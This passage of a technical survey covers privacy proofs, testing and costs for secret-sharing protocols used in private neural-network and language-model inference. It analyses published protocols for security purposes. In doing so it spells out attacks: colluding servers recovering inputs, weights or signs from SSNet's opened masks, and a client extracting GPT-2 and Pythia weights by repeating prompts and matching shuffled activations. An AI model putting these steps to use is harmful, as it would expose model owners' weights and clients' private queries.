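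A client can therefore learn something about the owner's weights even when the guarantee holds. If the weights are 3 and −2, a client who submits the inputs 1 and 0 receives the answer 3, which is the first weight. The trusted party would have given the client the same number, so this is not a leak under the definition used in the proof.

### The simulator

The formal definition turns this comparison into a task for an algorithm, the simulator, which has to produce a convincing imitation of what the colluders see without access to the secrets. A protocol is private if, for every set C of at most t−1 servers, there is an efficient simulator S such that, for all weights and all queries,

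(S(inputs of C, permitted outputs of C), everyone's outputs) and (view of C, everyone's outputs)

have the same distribution. Rented servers have no inputs or outputs of their own, so S gets only public facts such as the architecture. If the client joins the colluders, S also gets the query and the answer, and if the owner joins them, it gets the weights.

The colluders could work out from the imitation anything they can work out from their real view. S made the imitation without the secrets, so the colluders cannot learn anything about the secrets from the real view.

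The outputs appear on both sides of the comparison because a server's view alone may not show a leak. Suppose the servers are meant to produce shares of a random mask that none of them knows, but a careless protocol lets server 1 choose the mask. Server 1's view is then just a random number, which a simulator can imitate by picking another one. Only a comparison with the other servers' outputs shows that server 1's number is the mask. *Invoking Semi-Honest 2PC Simulators* gives the two-party version of the definition, which also compares a view together with the outputs.

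### The proof for one masked multiplication

The earlier example with p = 101 and t = 2 is small enough that we can carry out the whole proof on it. The weight 3 is shared with the polynomial 3 + 10z and the input 5 with 5 + 20z. The three servers each multiply their two shares and get 22, 25 and 24, which lie on the parabola 15 + 9z + 99z². The mask is 40, with degree-2 shares 56, 82 and 17 and degree-1 shares 43, 46 and 49. Adding the degree-2 shares to the products gives the masked products 78, 6 and 41, which the coordinator opens to get 55.

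Let server 1 be the coordinator and the only colluder, which gives it the largest view that a single server can have. It sees its input shares 13 and 25, its mask shares 56 and 43, all three masked products, the opened 55, and its output share, 55 − 43 = 12. The simulator gets 13, 25 and 12, and has to invent the rest:

1. It picks a random degree-2 mask share for server 1, say 20. Adding server 1's product, 22, gives the masked product 42.
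2. It picks two random numbers as the messages from servers 2 and 3, say 77 and 30.
3. It interpolates as the coordinator would: 3 × 42 − 3 × 77 + 30 = −75, or 26. This is the opened number.
4. It sets server 1's degree-1 mask share to 26 − 12 = 14, so that the output share comes out right.

The simulator chose three numbers at random, so each possible imitation has probability 1/101³. In a real run, the mask's parabola has three random coefficients. Three points determine a parabola, so the choices of coefficients correspond one-to-one with the combinations of server 1's mask share and the two incoming messages. Each possible real view therefore also has probability 1/101³, whatever the weight and the input are. The remaining numbers follow by the same arithmetic in both cases, so the real and imitated views have identical distributions.

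For general t, the mask has 2t−1 random coefficients, which the colluders' t−1 mask shares and the messages from t honest servers together determine. If n is larger than 2t−1, the simulator must therefore compute the other honest servers' messages by interpolation. The simulator in Liu and colleagues' appendix instead picks a separate random number for every honest server. This is correct for n = 2t−1, but with more servers the numbers would almost never lie on one polynomial of degree 2t−2, so the coordinator could tell them from real messages. This gap in the proof is easy to fix and does not affect the protocol.

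### Why the mask needs its full degree

The proof used all three random coefficients. If only the constant term were random, the mask's polynomial would be the constant 40. Every server would hold 40 as its share, and the coordinator could subtract it.

The secrets would be exposed even if the coordinator did not have the 40. It would still have 55 + 9z + 99z², whose coefficients 9 and 99 come from the product's polynomial. Server 1 has the value of that polynomial at z = 1, which is 22, so the product is 22 − 9 − 99 = −86, or 15. Server 1 also has the sum of the weight and its slope, 13, and the sum of the input and its slope, 25. The two slopes multiply to 99. The only pairs that fit are a weight of 3 with an input of 5 and a weight of 43 with an input of −2.

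A subtler and more likely mistake is to use the degree-1 sharing, 40 + 3z, for both steps. The coefficient 99 then stays visible, and server 1 learns that (13 − weight) × (25 − input) = 99 modulo 101. This equation alone does not determine either secret. But the guarantee is supposed to hold even if the owner colludes with server 1, and the owner knows that the weight is 3. Together they can solve 10 × (25 − input) = 99 modulo 101 to get the client's input, 5.

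Liu and colleagues add a random sharing of zero to their truncation masks for the same reason. Without it, a mask's higher coefficients would depend on the sharings of its bits. *Is MPC Secure?* describes an MPC framework whose multiplication code left out such a zero sharing. The omission allowed an adversary to reconstruct raw data.

### Perfect, statistical and computational privacy

In the proof above, the real and simulated views have exactly the same distribution. This is perfect privacy, and it holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Shamir's scheme has the same property.

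Statistical privacy allows the distribution of what colluders see to differ slightly between inputs. The statistical distance between two such distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distance is ε, colluders guessing which of two equally likely scans a client sent are right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, regardless of their computing power.

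Computational privacy only requires that no efficient algorithm can tell the views apart with more than a negligible advantage. A system offers only this level of privacy if its servers expand masks from short seeds. Ten million truly random masks for a 31-bit prime take about 310 million random bits. If they all come from one 128-bit seed, only 2¹²⁸ of the 2³¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences can occur, and an unlimited adversary could try every seed until the opened numbers yielded plausible data. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about ten trillion years, so the practical danger is a flaw in the generator, which colluding servers could exploit years later if they kept their records.

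An owner or client gives up fairly little by accepting this, because the encrypted connections between the servers already rely on computational assumptions. The perfect guarantee therefore never protected against someone who records all the traffic. In return, the generator halves the total communication for a multiplication.

The seeds also become part of the setup. Liu and colleagues take their method for generating sharings of zero from Cramer and colleagues, whose general construction would give each of 63 servers about 5 × 10¹⁷ seeds. When n = 2t−1, one seed per pair of servers is enough. Any n numbers then lie on a polynomial of degree at most 2t−2, and they share zero if their sum, weighted by the interpolation multipliers, is zero. Each pair expands its seed into a number, which one server adds to its total and the other subtracts. Each server then divides its total by its own multiplier,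 so the contributions cancel in the weighted sum.

### From one layer to a network

Liu and colleagues use Ran Canetti's 2001 universal composability framework, which lets them prove each building block separately instead of starting again for every architecture. In the proof for a larger protocol, an imaginary trusted party carries out each smaller step. The proof for ReLU, for instance, only has to cover one opened number, y = 2a + r, because trusted parties handle the comparison and the final multiplications. Canetti's theorem then allows the real protocols to replace the trusted parties.

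Privacy for a whole network is proved by replacing the real messages in the view with simulated ones, one layer at a time, until the entire view is simulated. Each replacement changes the view's distribution by at most that layer's error, so the total error is at most the sum of the layers' errors. The layers can be combined this way because each one starts and ends with shares, and any t−1 of these look random.

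At the end, a colluding client receives shares of the answer from all the servers, so the simulator must simulate those too. It has the answer and the colluders' t−1 shares, giving it t points, which determine the polynomial. In the example, the answer 15 and server 1's share 12 give the line 15 − 3z, so the other two shares must be 9 and 6, as they are in the real run.

Canetti's earlier framework, usually called stand-alone, covers protocols that run one after another. Universal composability also covers protocols that run at the same time, including many copies of the same protocol. A cloud service that answers several clients at once needs this stronger guarantee.

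A proof by composition assumes that a trusted party performs some steps, then replaces that party with protocols, so it fails if any of those protocols is insecure. Liu and colleagues correctly prove that their comparison is private if a trusted party computes the running products. But the one-round protocol they use in its place reveals which factors are zero, and this reveals the secret.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make in long proofs. Skalka and Near (2024), in *Language-Based Security for Low-Level MPC*, describe current proof methods for such protocols as mainly manual, tedious and error-prone. They are developing a programming language to help enforce the security properties. Hu (2025), in *ABY3 Multiplication and Array Shuffling*, formalised a simulation proof for a three-server multiplication so that a computer can check it. This proof covers only one building block, with additive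 shares and semi-honest servers, which is much less than a full neural network with t-out-of-n sharing.

### How small errors add up

Liu and colleagues' masks for truncation and comparison are slightly non-uniform because the servers build them from random bits, and all zeros and all ones both represent zero. Each mask's statistical distance from uniform is about 2^−ℓ.

With a 31-bit prime and ten million openings, the total is at most 10⁷/2³¹, or about 0.47%. Colluders who would otherwise guess right half the time could then be right at most 50.47% of the time. The 0.47% is an upper bound on their advantage, not the share of the data that leaks.

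| Use | Masks made from bits | Bound, 31-bit prime | Bound, 61-bit prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query to Liu and colleagues' largest test network | about 20,700 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 110 trillion |
| 480 such queries | about 10 million | 0.47% | 1 in 230 billion |

A language model uses up this allowance much faster. *Curl*, by Santos, Mouris and colleagues, describes a system for private language models and counts at least 3.6 million inner products for 64 tokens on GPT-2, each followed by a truncation. With a 31-bit prime, the truncations alone would bring the bound to 0.17% for a single query.

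The original method for making these masks checks that each one is smaller than p and starts again if it is not. Liu and colleagues write that they omit this check "for larger primes", without giving a size. They mention primes of 31, 61 and 127 bits, and use the 31-bit prime in their experiments. The measured traffic indicates that they skipped the check even for this prime. By their formulas for network traffic, preparing a query to the largest network takes about 17 megabytes per server without the check and about 40 with it, and they measured 18.3.

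The servers could remove this deviation with little extra work. Because only the bad pattern has 31 ones, they can subtract the sum of the shared bits from 31, multiply the result by a fresh random number, open the product, and discard the mask if the product is zero. A non-zero product reveals only that the bits are not all ones, because the random factor makes all non-zero values equally likely. By Liu and colleagues' figures, this check takes about three field elements per mask, in addition to the 93 for making the bits.

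### The dispute over probabilistic truncation

In the toy field with p = 127, the servers truncated the product 30 using the mask 40. They opened 102 and got 7, while the exact quotient is 7.5. With the mask 42, they would have opened 104 and got 8. The mask therefore determines both how the result rounds and the opened number, which every server sees.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* that this creates a hidden security problem in many truncation protocols. In the usual specification, the trusted party rounds up with a probability equal to the discarded fraction and keeps its choice secret, so 7.5 becomes 7 or 8 with equal probability. The simulator must invent an opened number without knowing which result was chosen. In a real run, the product 30 and the opened number 102 always occur with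 the result 7, but in a simulated run they would occur with 8 half the time. Because the definition must hold for every input, a test may use the product to distinguish real runs from simulated ones, so no simulator can meet this specification.

Some researchers moved to exact truncation, which takes more communication. According to Harth-Kitzerow and Carle's *Truncation Untangled*, the two-server system Orca kept probabilistic rounding but stopped using the randomness that masks the input. Santos and colleagues kept the protocol and changed the specification. Their trusted party picks a random cutoff, rounds up if the discarded part of the number is above it, and reveals the cutoff to the adversary. For example, if the discarded part is the last two binary digits and their value is 2, the cutoffs 0 and 1 round the number up, and 2 and 3 round it down. The simulator can then build an opened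 number that fits the cutoff. Santos and colleagues prove an existing protocol secure under this definition in the stand-alone framework.

Both sides agree on what the protocols do. The remaining question is whether the cutoff does any harm. The cutoff alone is a random number independent of the secret. It helps someone learn about the secret only if they also learn the rounded result, which stays in shares inside a network.

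Santos and colleagues argue that the cutoff reveals nothing more even then, because rounding results alone reveal the discarded part over many runs. For both cases, they give the statistical distance after m runs as 1 − (1 − δ)^m, where the two inputs' discarded parts differ by a fraction δ of a unit. The formula is correct when the cutoffs are visible but gives too high a distance when they are not. For discarded parts of 0.50 and 0.51, the distance after 100 runs is 63% with the cutoffs and about 8% without them.

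The difference could matter for a model with a single linear layer, where a client colluding with a server could work out extra digits of the score by sending the same query many times. In a deep network, random rounding in the earlier layers changes the final score from run to run, which probably hides this effect. The new definition therefore looks acceptable for inference, although the cutoff should appear in the statement of what leaks.

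Liu and colleagues' theorem has a related flaw, because it compares the protocol to a trusted party that truncates exactly, which the protocol does not do. When the product is 30, exact truncation gives 7, but the protocol gives 7 for 80 of the 127 possible masks, 8 for 32 and 6 for 15. The claim that the protocol matches this trusted party is therefore false if taken literally. Their privacy argument still holds, since the opened number is uniformly random whatever the product is. A repair like that of Santos and colleagues should work here too. The trusted party would pick the opened number at random, round as the protocol would, and reveal the number.

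### What a complete statement names

A claim such as "secure against ten colluding servers" leaves out most of what a user needs to know. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) provides part of a common vocabulary in ISO/IEC 4922-2, a standard on computation with secret sharing, and lists machine learning among its possible uses. The scope in BSI's *Information security secure multiparty computation mechanisms based on secret sharing* includes addition, subtraction, multiplication by a constant, shared random numbers and multiplication, "with their parameters and properties". The general part of the series defines the participating parties and the cryptographic properties, according to BSI's *Information security secure multiparty computation general*. The listed operations are enough for linear layers. The list is open-ended but does not name truncation or activation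 functions, so a supplier who cites the standard should state the guarantee for those steps separately.

The table applies a fuller checklist to Liu and colleagues' protocol with 63 parties, assuming a safe comparison and the repaired definition of truncation.

| Item | Question | Entry for this protocol |
|---|---|---|
| n | How many servers take part? | 63 |
| t | How many shares recover a secret? | 32, so up to 31 servers may collude |
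| Adversary | How do corrupted servers behave, and when does the adversary choose them? | Semi-honest, chosen before the start, with limited computing power |
| Permitted leakage | What may colluders learn? | The architecture, the outputs they are entitled to, and the opened numbers that determine rounding |
| Setup | What must be in place beforehand? | Private, authenticated channels and shared seeds |
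| Security level | How close are the real and simulated views? | Computational, plus a statistical error of about 2⁻³¹ for each mask made from bits |

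## How the guarantee is tested, and protocols that fail the test

Papers on secure inference usually report the accuracy of the answers, the time per query and the amount of data the servers send. These figures are useful, but they would be the same if the protocol hid nothing. For example, Duan and colleagues report that their system, SSNet, recognises handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the unprotected network. If SSNet's trusted source replaced every additive mask with 0 and every multiplicative mask with 1, the accuracy, time and traffic would not change, but the server that opens masked values would see the actual values.

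### Tests on shares

The easiest privacy test feeds t−1 shares to an interpolation routine and checks that it does not return the secret. With t = 3, the line through the shares of servers 1 and 2 has the value s − 2a₂ at zero, where a₂ is the random coefficient of z². The test therefore catches a program that omits this coefficient, but it misses one that generates bad random numbers. For example, if t = 2, p = 101 and the client's software only picks slopes from 0 to 9, server 1 cannot interpolate, but a share of 25 reveals that the input lies between 16 and 25.

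A uniformity test would catch this. The tester splits one secret many times and counts how often each share value occurs. Here only ten of the 101 values would appear. The tester also has to look at several shares together, because a reused slope leaves each share uniformly random on its own.

With a 31-bit prime, two shares have 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations, so these tests work better on a copy of the program that uses a small prime. A small prime also makes small errors easier to detect. In the masks that Liu and colleagues build from random bits, zero is twice as likely as any other value. With p = 127, a sample of 10,000 masks would contain about 156 zeros, compared with 79 if the masks were uniform. A tester using p = 2³¹ − 1 would need about 20 billion masks to find 20 zeros where uniform masks would give 10.

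With a small prime, a single step can be tested exactly. The masked multiplication with three servers and t = 2 uses six random coefficients, so with p = 5 there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible runs for each pair of secrets, or 390,625 for all 25 pairs. A laptop can run all of them and check that each possible view of a server occurs equally often for every pair of secrets. This amounts to a proof for that step and that prime, although it would miss a bug that only appears with large numbers, such as an overflow.

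Pictures of shares are much weaker evidence. Duan and colleagues print the three servers' shares of a convolution's output, which look like noise. But an image masked with random numbers from a publicly known seed would look just as noisy, and anyone could remove the mask. The pictures also omit the messages and opened values. SSNet's shares should look like noise because they are ordinary Shamir shares, but its weaknesses are in the values the servers open.

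### Attacks trained on a coalition's view

*DT-SIM* (Bates and Near, 2024) uses machine learning to look for leaks in everything the colluders see. It runs a protocol thousands of times and trains two decision trees to predict the honest party's secret bits. One tree gets the colluders' whole view, and the other gets only their own inputs and outputs. If the tree with the whole view makes fewer mistakes, the protocol leaks. The second tree is needed because the permitted output can reveal a lot by itself. For instance, when two parties add their numbers, each can find the other's number by subtracting its own from the sum.

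In one experiment, the tool flagged all 500 randomly generated protocols as insecure, using at most 4,000 training runs per tree. Bates and Near also planted bugs in two standard two-party protocols. The tool caught biased random numbers in the sharing step in nearly all cases. It often missed them in the multiplications, especially when the protocol used Beaver triples, because a decision tree is bad at working backwards through several steps of arithmetic. The random numbers in the view also make it harder for the tree to learn, so it may miss a small leak. The tool therefore only ever reports "insecure" or "maybe secure".

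*Is MPC Secure?* applies a similar idea to widely used software. Its tool, MPCGuard, picks two very different secrets, runs the program 2,000 times with each, and trains a neural network to tell from the view which secret the program used. It found leaks in 12 of 29 implementations in the frameworks CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and MP-SPDZ, and the developers confirmed them all. Two of the leaks came from bugs that a proof of the protocol would not have revealed. In one, a wrongly declared variable type made a random-number function return the same value every time, but only for certain ranges. In the other, one of the two parties generated all the Beaver triples and so knew the masks.

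The same experiments show that a negative result is weak evidence of security. MPCGuard's network has separate parts for modular arithmetic and for operations on bits. Of three standard types of neural network tested on the same programs, two found none of the 12 leaks and the third found one. Even MPCGuard's own network found only seven of the leaks after the researchers padded the views with random numbers to ten times their length.

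MPCGuard also reports a leak only if the full view improves the network's accuracy by at least ten percentage points. A program that revealed the secret completely in one run out of ten would raise accuracy from 50% to about 55%, so it would usually pass. The tool is also poor at detecting weak random-number generators, whose output passes any simple test for randomness.

The 29 implementations use additive or replicated sharing, so the results don't directly apply to Shamir-based systems. Scale also limits testing. One of MPCGuard's harder cases had 9,664 numbers in each view, whereas a server in Liu and colleagues' largest test sends about 700,000 field elements per query. Testers therefore have to examine one operation at a time and can miss a mask that the program uses in two operations.

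It also matters which servers the test treats as colluding. MPCGuard's adversary always controls the first party. In a protocol with a coordinator, a test that records only what the other servers see would miss anything visible only to the coordinator.

### SSNet's truncation mask

Duan and colleagues claim privacy against t−1 colluding servers, but their paper has no simulation proof. The published steps can be checked by hand, and they show that one server learns a good deal, no matter how large t is. This applies to the 2024 version of the protocol, and a later version could use different masks.

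To truncate a secret x by a factor r, the servers add a mask α, and one of them, the elite server, opens x + α. The trusted source always chooses α = e·r for some integer e, so that the mask divides evenly by r. The elite server divides x + α by r, rounds down and shares the result, and the servers then subtract e.

Adding a multiple of r to a number does not change its remainder when divided by r. Suppose x = 1,234, r = 16 and e = 5,000. The mask is 80,000, and the elite server opens 81,234. Both 81,234 and 1,234 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 16. The elite server therefore learns this remainder for every output that the servers truncate.

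The servers are about to discard these least significant digits, but someone who knows the weights can use them to recover the query. Suppose two inputs are 13 and 10, and a layer computes 3 × 13 − 2 × 10 = 19 and 13 + 10 = 23. With r = 16, the elite server sees the remainders 3 and 7. If the model owner colludes with it, they can solve 3a − 2b = 3 and a + b = 7 modulo 16. Substituting b = 7 − a gives 5a = 17, which is 1 modulo 16, so a = 13 and b = 10.

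The same method should work on a real image. A convolution with 16 filters of 5 × 5 turns 784 pixels into 9,216 outputs, so the two colluders have far more equations than unknowns and could normally solve for every pixel modulo r. Duan and colleagues use 16-bit inputs and do not give a value for r, but 2¹⁶ would be a natural choice for reducing 32-bit products to 16 bits. With that choice, one server and the owner, whose collusion the threat model explicitly allows, could recover the whole image.

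The mask is also too small to hide the rest of the number. The source picks α between 0 and 2³², while the field has about 2⁴⁵ elements, so the sum never wraps around. With r = 2¹⁶, the elite server obtains the truncated output plus a number e between 1 and 65,536. If the output is −20,000, the sum is zero or negative about 31% of the time, and such a sum reveals that the output is negative.

### SSNet's masks for ReLU and pooling

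For ReLU, the servers multiply x by a random positive mask β, and the elite server opens x·β. It replaces negative results with zero and sends the output to the other servers in plain text. They remove the mask by multiplying the output by their shares of 1/β.

To apply ReLU, the elite server has to see the sign of x·β, which is also the sign of x because β is positive. It also learns whenever x is zero, because x·β is then zero too. Allowing β to be any non-zero field element would hide the sign, but the server could then no longer apply ReLU to the opened number. The bitwise comparison described earlier is slow because it keeps the sign hidden, so part of SSNet's speed comes from revealing it.

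The opened number also narrows down the size of x. Duan and colleagues limit x to 16 bits and β to 28 bits so that the product never wraps around. The opened number is therefore the ordinary integer product of x and β, so x divides it. If x = 77 and β = 13, the elite server opens 1001, which leaves 1, 7, 11, 13, 77, 91, 143 and 1001 as the candidates for x. A 44-bit product is still easy to factor and typically leaves a few dozen candidates.

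If a pooling layer follows, all values in a window must use the same β so that the elite server can compare or add them. Suppose a window contains 12, 18, −7 and 30, and β = 1001. The elite server opens 12,012, 18,018, −7,007 and 30,030. It can divide these by one another to get the exact ratios between the secrets. It can also compute their greatest common divisor, 1001, which is the mask, and divide by it to recover all four secrets.

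This works whenever the secrets in the window have no common factor. Four random integers have none about 92% of the time. Real activations are not random integers, and windows with several zeros are harder, but the server would probably recover most windows completely.

The leaks can also be combined. In a convolution followed by max pooling, the elite server learns each output's remainder during truncation and the truncated output during pooling, which together give the exact output. If a client colludes with the server, each output gives them one equation for the filter's weights. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights and a constant, so 26 suitable outputs would be enough to recover the filter, and a single image provides hundreds.

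The shares stored on the servers are still safe from t−1 colluders, since the errors affect only the opened values. MPCGuard's method would probably find the ReLU leak immediately if given one positive and one negative secret, because the sign of the opened number would always identify the secret.

### The attack on shuffled activations

Some systems for language models save time by showing a client the intermediate values and letting it compute functions such as GELU without encryption. The servers shuffle the values into a new random order each time, since the position of a number doesn't matter for GELU. Earlier papers argued that nobody could guess the right order, because a list of 100 numbers has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. They also showed that the original and shuffled lists have almost no correlation.

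Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that an attacker does not need to guess the order. Their attacker is a semi-honest client who can choose its prompts and repeat them tens of thousands of times. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It sends the same prompt again and again. Truncation rounds slightly differently each time, so the intermediate values change a little from run to run.
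2. It matches each number in one shuffled list with the nearest number in another. If one run gives 0.8000, −0.3100 and 0.0500 and the next gives 0.0501, 0.8001 and −0.3099, the correct matching is obvious. For long lists, the attacker uses a standard algorithm that minimises the total squared difference.
3. It now has many input and output lists for each linear layer, all in a consistent order, and solves the resulting linear equations for the weights.

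The attacker gets the rows and columns of each weight matrix in a shuffled order and never learns the original order. The shuffling does not protect the model, because reordering a layer's neurons leaves the network's answers unchanged as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

The attack relies on the random rounding that makes truncation efficient. With exact truncation, repeating a prompt would give the same values every time, so the attacker would gain no new equations. The attacker would then need different prompts that produce nearly equal values, which are hard to find because prompts consist of whole tokens.

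Li, Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two small language models, using about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. With 18 fractional bits, the default in one common framework, they matched more than 99% of the numbers correctly. The recovered weights typically differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01.

The table shows how well the stolen models predict text from Wikipedia, measured by perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, because it means the model gave the actual next words a higher probability.

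| Version of the model | GPT-2 | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.11 | 31.81 |
| Stolen | 47.92 | 44.46 |
| Stolen, after a few minutes of further training | 21.15 | 32.43 |

The paper estimates that the queries cost less than a dollar per model at the prices of ordinary commercial models, but secure inference takes far more computing. If each query took ten seconds, the 49,000 queries would take almost six days. An owner could notice a client sending the same prompt for that long, and the recovered weights become less accurate as models get larger. The result for small models still shows that a large number of possible orders does not make a protocol secure, since the attacker never has to search through them.

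The experiments involve a client and a single server, but the attack does not depend on the number of servers. In a t-out-of-n system that shows shuffled values to the client, one client could extract the weights without any server's help, so raising t would not prevent the attack.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof covers every attack within its model, including attacks no tester has thought of, and a computer can check it for mistakes. In *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security* (2018), Haagh, Karbyshev and colleagues used EasyCrypt, a program that checks cryptographic proofs step by step. They formalised additive and replicated sharing and applied them to Maurer's protocol for adding and multiplying shared secrets. For semi-honest parties, they also proved that a standard cryptographic definition of privacy is equivalent to non-interference, a property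 from programming-language research. Here, non-interference means that changing the honest parties' secrets does not change what the colluders see. The equivalence is useful because researchers already have good methods for proving that two programs behave the same way.

*Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations* (2021) also uses EasyCrypt and defines private sharing with two short programs. The first splits the real secret and returns the corrupted parties' shares. The second returns shares produced by a simulator that is given the list of corrupted parties but not the secret. A proof must then show that nobody can tell the two programs' outputs apart.

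A checker can prove only properties it can express. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) proves that a three-party sharing step produces uniform shares that are independent of the input. It does not prove that the whole addition protocol built on that step is private, because simulation proofs are hard to express in its logic. Its proof covers the same property as a statistical test for uniform shares, but establishes it with certainty.

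For a neural network with Shamir shares, a complete machine-checked proof would also have to cover degree reduction, truncation and comparison, and how they fit together. The effort would be especially worthwhile for comparison, because a checker would have rejected a security proof for Liu and colleagues' leaky one-round version. But checking the proof would not catch mistakes that programmers make when implementing the protocol.

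### Testing the software

Programmers usually write secure computations in a high-level language, and a compiler translates them into steps on shares. *Cost-Effective Testing of MPC Compilers* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) describes BabelFuzz, a tool that tests these compilers by generating random programs, translating each into the compiler's language and into ordinary Python, and comparing the results. In tests of four compilers, it found 27 bugs that silently produced wrong answers, with at least one in each compiler. The compilers' developers have fixed 15 of them.

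In one example for MP-SPDZ, a program reads a secret input of 1, stores its square in a list, and overwrites that entry with 0. It then doubles the input and reveals the result and the list entry. The correct output is 2 and 0, but MP-SPDZ returned 2 and 1. When the tool changed the 0 to 0 × 1, which should have no effect, the bug disappeared.

Watzinger and colleagues looked for wrong answers, not leaks, but one bug can cause both. In this example, the program revealed the square of a secret that it should already have erased. The other output revealed the secret anyway, but in another program the same bug could expose a number that was supposed to stay hidden. The generated programs mostly use whole numbers, so the results are weaker evidence about fixed-point arithmetic, which neural networks need.

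Programmers also increasingly let AI models write such code. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tested eight language models on 205 repair tasks from five MPC frameworks. The best model's patches passed the ordinary tests in 22.9% of the tasks. Additional checks for security and numerical accuracy rejected 11% to 40% of the passing patches, depending on the model. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so these success rates are already out of date, but human programmers also write code that works without being secure.

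Most of the rejections the paper details came from a scanner that searches for suspicious patterns, such as a value revealed inside a loop or a random-number generator not meant for cryptography. Such a scanner is quick and can find weak generators that MPCGuard misses, but it cannot determine whether a suitable mask hides the revealed value. It would probably flag many correct protocols for opening masked values and could overlook SSNet's masks, so someone still has to check each opening by hand.

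### A test plan for a new system

The first check is the easiest and needs only pen and paper. The designers list every number that any server or client sees in the clear and work out which values it can take for a given secret. SSNet's masks would have failed this check.

For the trained attacks, the testers should first plant some bugs, such as a constant mask, a reused mask or a missing sharing of zero. If the classifier misses these, its failure to find a leak in the real program is not evidence that the program is secure. The testers should also record the views of several coalitions, always including some with the coordinator. With five servers and t = 3, there are only ten pairs to test, but with 21 servers and t = 11, there are 352,716 groups of ten, so the testers have to choose a few for each role that a server can play.

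The last four steps in the table test the code and need repeating after every change to it.

| Step | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List every opened number and its possible values | Masks that reveal a sign, a zero, a remainder or a ratio | Leaks from combinations of numbers |
| Prove privacy by simulation, including every sub-protocol, and have a computer check the proof | Any leak in the design, under the stated assumptions | Differences between the design and the code |
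| Run each operation with a tiny prime and every possible random choice | Any leak in that operation with that prime | Overflows, and masks reused between operations |
| Train classifiers on the views of several coalitions, after planting bugs | Leaks about as obvious as the planted ones | Subtle leaks and weak random-number generators |
| Compare the answers with those of an ordinary program | Wrong answers on the tested inputs | Leaks that leave the answer unchanged |
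| Scan the code for openings and sources of randomness, and review each one | Accidental openings and unsuitable generators | Whatever the reviewer also overlooks |

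## What more servers and a higher threshold cost

A protocol can pass every privacy test and still be too slow or too expensive to use. The time for one query is roughly

time ≈ rounds × round-trip delay + traffic of the busiest server ÷ its bandwidth + computation.

The number of rounds depends on the network's layers and how the servers compare numbers, but not on n or t. Liu and colleagues' smallest test network has three linear layers, which take one round each, and two ReLU layers, which take three rounds each. That makes 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 rounds, or 0.36 seconds at a delay of 40 milliseconds per round. They measured 0.37 seconds with three servers and 0.48 seconds with 63.

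With n servers, opening one value takes 2(n−1) field elements of traffic in total. The average per server is 2(1 − 1/n), which stays below 2 for any n. But the coordinator handles every element, so its load grows in proportion to n−1. It also has to interpolate each value from 2t−1 shares.

In preprocessing, the average traffic levels off in the same way, but the computation keeps growing because every mask is a weighted sum of random numbers from all n servers.

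The threshold affects these costs mostly through the rule n ≥ 2t−1, which requires two more servers for each additional colluder an owner wants to tolerate.

### From 3 to 63 servers

Liu and colleagues ran all their tests on 11 machines, each with a 64-core processor and 512 gigabytes of memory. The local network had a delay of 0.3 milliseconds and a shared 15-gigabit connection. The slow network had a delay of 40 milliseconds and at most 100 megabits per second. The table shows their results for a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. Each cell in the last three columns lists the online phase first and preprocessing second.

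| Servers | Colluders the design allows | Local network (seconds) | Slow network (seconds) | Traffic per server (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.020 / 0.18 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.92 / 12.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.030 / 0.25 | 1.3 / 2.8 | 2.47 / 16.2 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.033 / 0.34 | 1.3 / 2.8 | 2.62 / 17.0 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.035 / 0.51 | 1.7 / 4.8 | 2.74 / 17.8 |
| 31 | 15 | 0.047 / 0.63 | 2.0 / 6.7 | 2.78 / 18.0 |
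| 63 | 31 | 0.096 / 1.21 | 4.6 / 10.7 | 2.83 / 18.3 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.4 and 4.3 seconds for the online phase with 63 servers, but its abstract agrees with its tables.)

Raising the number of permitted colluders from one to ten adds about 40% to the online time on the slow network. The increase is small because inference needs 25 rounds whatever n is, and these take one second in total. The online traffic almost exactly matches the formula, 2.88 × (1 − 1/n) megabytes.

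The last doubling, to 63 servers, adds more overhead. The total online traffic is 178 megabytes, and a single coordinator would have to send half of it, or 89 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, that would take about seven seconds, longer than the whole measured query. Either several servers shared the coordinating or the speed limit did not apply to one server's combined traffic. The limit would apply in a real deployment, so the servers should divide the openings among themselves. Each would then send only about 2.8 megabytes.

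The shared machines distort the result in the other direction. Each of the 63 parties runs its matrix arithmetic on 16 cores, but groups of five or six had to share 64 cores. The computation might therefore be faster on separate machines.

On the slow network, preprocessing takes longer than the query at every server count, so a busy service would run out of prepared values. With 63 servers, it could then answer about 235 queries an hour, one after another, compared with nearly 790 if it had an unlimited supply of those values. Traffic per query, including preprocessing, grows from 44 megabytes with three servers to 1.3 gigabytes with 63.

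### The price of a comparison that does not leak

These times rely on the one-round comparison that exposes the secrets. For their own tests, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the multiplication tree and reran the protocol with the 61-bit prime. They used 11 smaller machines and a slow network with the same delay and bandwidth. On what appears to be the same four-layer neural network, 63 servers took 45.2 seconds online when 20 could collude, and the traffic per server was 42.8 megabytes instead of 2.8.

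The leak accounts for only part of the difference. By the formulas, the safe comparison multiplies the traffic for a ReLU by about 2.4. The longer prime multiplies it by another 4.7, because the servers have twice as many bits to compare and each field element takes eight bytes instead of four. An owner with a small network could keep the 31-bit prime and avoid most of the increase.

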